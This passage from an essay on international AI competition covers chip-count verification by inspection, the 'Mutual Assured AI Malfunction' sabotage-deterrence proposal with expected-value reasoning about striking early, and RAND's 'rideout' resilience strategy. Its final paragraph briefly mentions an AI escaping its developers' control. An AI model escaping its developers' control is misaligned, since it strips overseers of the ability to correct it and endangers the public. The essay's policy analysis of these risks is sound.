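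Suppose a country declares 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a forbidden run. If every chip keeps a usable record, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. But they could not sample undeclared chips. Better training methods also reduce the number of chips a developer needs, so a limit that works now may be too loose in a few years.

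Inspectors would also have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden work. A data centre that answers customers' questions and one that runs AI agents to design the next model may look the same from outside. Inside access could let inspectors tell them apart, but Anthropic will not show its models' architecture even to METR, which it chose itself. It would have much stronger reasons to keep out inspectors from a rival country.

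Inspectors may also have less time to catch cheating with AI than with missiles. A country needs months or years to build enough hidden missiles to matter, but once an AI model exists, its owner can run thousands of copies on chips it already has. Inspectors might discover a violation only after it has given the violator an advantage.

### Sabotage as deterrence

One untried proposal would avoid the need for a verified treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argued that rivals could deter each other by threatening sabotage. If a state tried to gain dominance through AI, others would disable its project, first by covert means or cyberattack and, if necessary, by bombing its data centres. The paper called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and argued that it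 already described the situation between the major powers.

Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, so a country with secure weapons can wait. A saboteur has to act before the rival's project succeeds, while it is still unclear whether the project is dangerous. The threat of sabotage could therefore create its own pressure to strike early.

Suppose a government thinks a rival's project has a 30 percent chance of leading to dominance, which the government would count as a loss of 100. Sabotage would bring a loss of 20, including the risk of war, and would work 80 percent of the time. Acting now has an expected gain of 0.3 × 80 − 20 = 4. If the government could wait a year to learn whether the danger was real, and sabotage would work just as well then, its expected gain would be 0.3 × (80 − 20) = 18, so it should wait. But if the rival is protecting its data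 centres and sabotage would work only 30 percent of the time next year, the expected gain from waiting falls to 0.3 × (30 − 20) = 3, and the government should attack now, even though the project is probably harmless.

The saboteur's reason to hurry is also the builder's reason to harden and hide its project. OpenAI decided, for safety, to train its most capable models without internet access, which would also make remote sabotage harder. A rival that could no longer use a cyberattack might have to choose between bombing and doing nothing.

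Hendrycks and colleagues hoped that rivals could reduce these dangers by agreeing on which projects would provoke sabotage, placing data centres away from cities, and showing one another enough of a project to make clear that it was not a bid for dominance. Clear warning of what would provoke sabotage would help, but it would require much of the inspection that the threat of sabotage was supposed to replace. The builder would also have to reveal the location and progress of a project that others had threatened to destroy.

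### Riding out the race

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States prepare to survive whatever course the race takes, rather than try to win or slow it. The country would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons, so that leaders would still have choices if a rival moved ahead. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before deciding how to respond.

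Rideout applies Jervis's lesson from the hydrogen bomb debate, that a state can wait only if it can safely come second. In the earlier example, where the risk of disaster was 20 percent and losing was four times as bad as winning was good, a country needed to be 67 percent sure of its rival's restraint before holding back. If better defences made losing only a quarter as bad as winning was good, that figure would fall to 33 percent. This change would not require a treaty or inspections, although both could still help.

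The strategy depends on countries being able to defend themselves against a rival that builds superintelligence first. If that rival could disable every other country's weapons, ordinary resilience would not protect them. Some preparations could also alarm China, because a cyber unit that can counter an enemy's AI in wartime can probably attack its data centres in peacetime. Repairing software, protecting power grids and keeping backup communications are easier to recognise as defensive. These measures would also limit the damage from an AI that escaped its developers' control, whichever country had built it.
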